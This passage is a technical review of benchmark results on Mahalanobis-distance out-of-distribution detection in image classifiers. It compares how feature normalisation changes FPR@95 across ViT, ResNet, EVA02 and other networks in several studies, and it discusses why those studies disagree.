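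Excluding the ResNets, SwinV2 benefits most and EVA02 least, but the family predicts the gain less well than the individual checkpoint does. Among the plain ViT-B/16 networks with ImageNet-21k pretraining, normalisation improves the miil checkpoint by 16.7 points, augreg2 by 16.0 and the original weights by 3.4, but worsens augreg by 2.6. A poor raw result doesn't guarantee a large gain, as the tiny EVA02 only improves from 51.0% to 48.1%.

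Large-scale pretraining helps detection a great deal but makes little difference to the gain from normalisation. Normalisation lowers the mean from 36.6% to 29.8% for the 26 networks with pretraining beyond ImageNet-1k, and from 48.3% to 42.2% for the 17 others, leaving out the contrastive ResNet.

The choice of network still matters more than the correction. With normalised features, the average FPR@95 ranges from 17.7% for the large EVA02 to 52.5% for MLP-Mixer. Müller and Hein also tested SSD+, which trains a network specifically for this kind of detector. The best FPR@95 on NINCO for a ResNet-50 trained that way for 700 epochs was 65.7%, compared with 18.4% for an off-the-shelf ConvNeXtV2-L with normalised features.

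### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

Across the 44 networks, normalisation removes more false acceptances on near-OOD images in absolute terms, and slightly more on far-OOD images in proportion to the starting level. These are the means, with the networks that behave differently:

| Network | Near-OOD, raw | Near-OOD, normalised | Far-OOD, raw | Far-OOD, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean of the 44 networks** | 62.5% | 52.9% | 29.1% | 23.0% |
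| ViT-L/16 augreg | 36.4% | 41.9% | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 44.6% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| ViT-S/16 augreg | 56.7% | 56.0% | 23.4% | 15.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 augreg | 69.7% | 71.6% | 46.0% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% | 58.7% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 71.3% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Three networks get worse on the five-set average: the base-size augreg ViT (25.7% to 28.3%), the large augreg ViT (21.0% to 23.9%) and ResNet-50 (49.5% to 52.0%). The two augreg models get worse on both far-OOD and near-OOD images, but mostly on near-OOD ones. Their feature norms were already steady, so normalisation had little to correct. The two smaller augreg models, trained with the same recipe and pretraining data, improve by 8 and 14 points on far-OOD images and barely change on near-OOD ones. Leaving augreg features unnormalised therefore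 seems to help only the larger models.

The three ordinary ResNets behave differently, improving by 10 points or more on near-OOD images but getting worse on far-OOD images. ResNet-50 counts as an exception only because three of the five test sets are far-OOD. Müller and Hein do not explain the pattern, but far-OOD images may have long feature vectors in these networks, whose length increases the raw distance but does not affect the normalised distance. The synthetic unit tests loosely fit this explanation. The raw detector passes all 17 on all three ResNets, but after normalisation it fails one on ResNet-50 and one on ResNet-101.

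Which networks are exceptions also depends on the metric. By AUROC, normalisation again improves 41 of the 44 networks, but these now include ResNet-50 (86.5% to 87.5%). A small augreg ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k replaces it among the exceptions, with a loss of 0.1 points.

Results on the separate test sets show where there is room for improvement. For three base-size networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, FPR@95 changes as follows:

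| Test set | ConvNeXtV2-B | DeiT3-B | SwinV2-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 30.3% → 22.4% | 52.5% → 38.8% | 58.2% → 31.3% |
| SSB-hard | 53.8% → 46.9% | 72.8% → 62.8% | 81.4% → 62.0% |
| Textures | 30.4% → 26.5% | 47.0% → 42.0% | 41.5% → 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O | 9.4% → 7.8% | 21.4% → 15.6% | 23.2% → 9.7% |
| iNaturalist | 1.4% → 1.3% | 5.5% → 3.1% | 3.5% → 1.6% |

Normalisation improves every entry. The iNaturalist plants were nearly solved before normalisation, so that set is little use for comparing good detectors. On SSB-hard, another score beats the normalised distance on each of the three networks. The difference is large for SwinV2-B, where the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) gets 47.8%. Someone who expects OOD images from categories close to the training classes might reasonably prefer a logit-based score on that network.

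### How hidden ID images affect the comparison

The older test sets contain hidden ID images, most of all SSB-hard, where they make up 41.6%. If $h$ is the share of such images in a test set, $a$ the share of them that the detector accepts, and $f$ its acceptance rate on the real OOD images, then the measured rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}}=h\,a+(1-h)\,f.$$

When two detectors accept the same share of the hidden ID images, the term $ha$ is equal for both, and the measured difference is only $1-h$ times the real difference. Müller and Hein report averages for near-OOD images and for NINCO, which together imply a mean on SSB-hard of 71.2% for the raw distance and 62.9% for the normalised one. That gain of 8.3 points would correspond to about 14 points on the truly OOD images.

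Contamination therefore probably makes the benefit of normalisation look smaller than it is, though not necessarily for every detector, since one that wrongly rejects many of the hidden ID images gets a lower measured FPR@95. On NINCO, which avoids contamination, normalisation lowers mean FPR@95 by 10.9 points and again improves results on 41 networks. The three exceptions on NINCO are the tiny, base-size and large augreg ViTs.

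### CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

Normalisation also helps on small images. Müller and Hein tested eight networks with CIFAR-100 as ID data and six OOD sets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Normalisation lowered FPR@95 for all eight networks, reducing the mean from 52.5% to 44.1%. The mean fell from 37.3% to 27.6% for the five modern networks (four transformers and a ConvNeXt). For the three ResNet-type networks, it fell from 77.9% to 71.7%, which is still poor.

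Müller and Hein write that the differences are smaller than on ImageNet and suggest that the Mahalanobis distance has less severe problems at small scale. Their averages don't support this, since the average gain of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the gain on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 the description fits better, at least for the two transformers. Their raw FPR@95 is already 2.4% and 1.7%, and normalisation lowers it to 2.2% and 1.2%. Nearly all of the mean gain comes from three ResNet-type networks, which improve by 7 to 23 points.

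Müller and Hein left two contrastively trained ResNets out of these averages. Like the one on ImageNet, both depend on normalisation, which lowers their FPR@95 from around 80% to below 19% with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

### The 21 transformers

Janiak and colleagues tested only transformers, but at a wider range of training stages, including networks that were never fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Normalisation lowers the mean FPR@95 over the same five test sets from 40.4% to 37.6%. The median network improves by 2.0 points, but four networks get worse, the base-size and large augreg ViTs by about 3 points each and EVA02-L and DINOv2 by less than 1 point each.

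About two thirds of the total gain comes from four networks, three of which had no fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The largest single gain is for a BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, which improves from 43.6% to 29.8%. The fourth network is the small augreg ViT, which improves by 9.4 points on average but by only 1.0 on NINCO. Müller and Hein's results for that model show the same pattern, with a clear gain on far-OOD images and practically none on NINCO. This agreement is reassuring because the two groups' absolute numbers differ widely.

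There are few results for networks trained without labels. DINOv2 gets slightly worse with normalisation. Janiak and colleagues list a checkpoint of its successor, DINOv3, but report no results for it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Eleven checkpoints appear in both studies (for DeiT3-B the match is almost certain, and for the others the checkpoint names are identical). The arrows give the five-set average before and after normalisation:

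| Checkpoint | Accuracy, Müller and Hein | Accuracy, Janiak and colleagues | FPR@95, Müller and Hein | FPR@95, Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 augreg | 81.4% | 75.8% | 36.7% → 31.7% | 51.0% → 41.6% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 84.5% | 78.5% | 25.7% → 28.3% | 35.7% → 38.7% |
| ViT-L/16 augreg | 85.8% | 83.6% | 21.0% → 23.9% | 25.3% → 28.2% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg, ImageNet-1k only | 79.2% | 77.1% | 49.6% → 48.0% | 45.7% → 45.4% |
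| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86.2% | 85.4% | 43.2% → 28.1% | 33.5% → 27.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.2% | 86.1% | 28.2% → 22.4% | 29.7% → 27.1% |
| EVA02-S | 85.7% | 82.2% | 36.6% → 35.4% | 42.2% → 41.0% |
| EVA02-B | 88.7% | 82.2% | 25.5% → 21.0% | 40.8% → 38.2% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 84.8% | 19.7% → 17.7% | 37.0% → 37.8% |
| DeiT3-B, 384-pixel images | 86.7% | 83.8% | 39.8% → 32.5% | 40.7% → 38.8% |
| DeiT3-L | 87.7% | 85.7% | 34.9% → 30.1% | 36.6% → 34.2% |

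On these eleven checkpoints, normalisation gains an average of 3.8 points in Müller and Hein's results and slightly less than 2 in those of Janiak and colleagues. Comparing the same networks reduces the gap between the studies from almost 5 points to 2. Müller and Hein's headline figure is higher mainly because they included SwinV2, ConvNeXt, augreg2, miil and the contrastive ResNet, which gain a lot and which Janiak and colleagues left out. The direction of the change is the same in both studies for every checkpoint except EVA02-L.

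The remaining disagreement is about measurement. For EVA02-L, Janiak and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.8% and a raw FPR@95 of 37.0%, while the other study reports 90.1% and 19.7%. Janiak and colleagues report lower accuracy for all eleven checkpoints. The gap is largest, at more than 5 points, for EVA02-B, EVA02-L and the small and base-size augreg ViTs. The raw FPR@95 they report for these four is also 10 to 17 points higher. For the other seven, the difference ranges from 10 points lower to 6 points higher. Whatever lowers the accuracy therefore seems to worsen detection too.

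A different classifier could explain why the accuracies fall short of the published figures. Janiak and colleagues report accuracies for DINOv2 and for an EVA02 without fine-tuning. Neither model comes with a final layer for the 1,000 classes, so Janiak and colleagues must have obtained these predictions another way, perhaps by fitting a new linear layer. They may have done the same for every network. But the raw Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the classifier, so a different classifier can't explain why EVA02-L's result changes from 19.7% to 37.0%. The features, the covariance estimate or the test images must also differ.

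The most obvious possible explanation is a difference in image preprocessing. Each checkpoint is meant to be used with a particular image size, crop and pixel scaling, and a mismatch would usually hurt both accuracy and detection. The groups may also have used different feature vectors, such as the class token in one case and the average of the patch vectors in the other.

The results for the CLIP ViT-B/16 may reflect a difference of this second kind. With raw features, Müller and Hein report an FPR@95 of 57.2% on NINCO and Janiak and colleagues report 37.9%, but with normalised features the figures are much closer, at 35.8% and 33.6%. The two sets of features may point in similar directions and differ mostly in length, although a result from one network could also be a coincidence.

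An easy way to distinguish between most of these explanations would be to run each checkpoint's own final layer on the features that each group extracted. If the accuracy matches the published value, the preprocessing and the choice of output are right, and the cause lies in a later step, such as the number of training images used to estimate the covariance or the strength of its regularisation. If the accuracy is too low, the features are wrong for that checkpoint. Until someone does this, the differences between raw and normalised scores within each study are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

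### A third benchmark

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) examines which family of detectors suits which kind of network. Its ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its 20 coarse classes, and TinyImageNet. Its main networks are VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned ViT. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained each combination of network and training method five times. Neither of the two central studies repeats training like this, so they can't separate the effect of a training recipe from random variation between runs.

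The researchers grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far using distances between datasets in CLIP's feature space. They ranked 22 scores on each combination of training method, ID data and OOD data, then tested which scores were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. This avoids averaging error rates across easy and hard datasets, but it shows less about how much better one score is than another.

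Normalised features beat raw ones in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and in 61% of those on the ViT, but the normalised distance was rarely in the leading group. On VGG-13, logit-based scores such as energy did best on near-OOD images, while scores that use class means or the distance to decision boundaries did best on farther ones. On the ViT, most of the leading scores, like ViM, measured how much of a feature vector falls outside the main directions of the training data.

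The ranking changes on ImageNet with 47 pretrained models, where the normalised distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, and the raw distance was best in 6%. This supports Müller and Hein's conclusion with a different set of competitors, but the lead is smaller than their count of 30 networks out of 44 suggests. Part of the difference may come from how wins are counted, because a score can have the best average over five test sets without being the best on most of them.

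Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier judge detectors by the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. Suppose a system accepts images in order of familiarity, starting with the most familiar. At each point, the generalised risk is the share of all images that the system has accepted wrongly, and AUGRC averages this over the whole order. In their OOD comparisons, they use only ID images that the network classifies correctly, so the wrong acceptances are exactly the OOD images. If OOD images make up a share $e$ of the test data, it follows from the definition that

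$$\text{AUGRC}=e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})+\tfrac12e^2.$$

With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, raising the AUROC from 88% to 90% lowers the AUGRC from 15.5% to 15.0%. For a fixed test set, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC, so normalisation would count as a success on a network like ResNet-50, where it improves AUROC but not FPR@95. When the researchers repeated their ranking with FPR@95, the AUGRC winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 comparisons, though those groups were larger.

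They then tried to predict which detectors would do well on a new network, using only eight measures of neural collapse in its training features, such as how closely the class means align with the weights of the final layer. A predictor trained on VGG-13 produced good shortlists of detectors for ResNet-18. On the 47 ImageNet models and the fine-tuned ViTs, however, random shortlists of the same length did about as well, so these measures don't help a user pick a detector for the networks that matter most here.

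### Tuning, hindsight and sampling error

The normalised distance has no setting chosen using OOD images, unlike MahaVar's weight and the best possible radial exponents. There is still a milder form of selection, because Müller and Hein diagnosed the problem on SwinV2-B with NINCO, and that pair is also among their most impressive results. The gains on other networks and test sets are therefore better evidence.

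Choosing to normalise everything except the augreg models after reading the tables also relies on hindsight, and it gains very little on average. Even picking the better of raw and normalised features for each network, with full knowledge of the results, would lower Müller and Hein's mean only from 34.9% to 34.8%, and that of Janiak and colleagues from 37.6% to about 37.3%. Always normalising is therefore close to the best that any rule for choosing between the two could achieve on these networks. For someone who has already settled on a large augreg ViT, however, normalising is about three points worse than using raw features.

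Small differences between single networks are weak evidence. If a detector accepts 30% of NINCO's 5,879 images, the standard error would be about 0.6 points if the images were independent, and it is larger because images of the same class are not. A change from 49.3% to 49.2%, which counts among the 41 improvements, is therefore no evidence that a correction helps or hurts. The losses on the two larger augreg models are larger than this error and nearly the same size in both studies.

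### Uses outside the benchmarks

Applied work has begun to adopt normalised features, as in the 2026 detector for preclinical histopathology, which looks for unusual tissue in toxicity studies.

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use the Mahalanobis distance for a different purpose. Instead of rejecting unfamiliar inputs, their method gradually replaces the network's prediction with a cautious fallback chosen in advance. In its basic form, the prediction is

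$$p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_{\text{fallback}}(y\mid x),$$

where $T(x)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(-g(D(x)))$ is the trust in the network and $g$ is a small neural network that can never decrease as the distance $D$ grows. (For classification, they mix the logits and not the probabilities.) They train $g$ on held-out ID data alone. Some of those inputs lie farther from the training data than others, and if the network predicts worse on them, $g$ learns to lower the trust with distance. In tests on tables, text and images, including ImageNet, the method improved the calibration of classifiers under distribution shift.

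A detector only has to order distances correctly around one threshold, but this method uses the distance values themselves, so errors caused by the norm would matter at every distance. If a network behaves like SwinV2-B, an image with a very short feature vector gets a moderate raw distance, and the method would give the prediction too much weight.

Normalisation would fix that, but it would weaken Ziomek and colleagues' proven guarantee that trust falls to zero as the distance goes to infinity. With unit vectors, no image can lie more than 2 units from a class mean, so the squared Mahalanobis distance cannot exceed $4/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in the shared covariance. Trust then has a lower limit above zero. When $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny, this limit may be too low to matter, but a user who relies on the guarantee would have to check the limit for their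 network.
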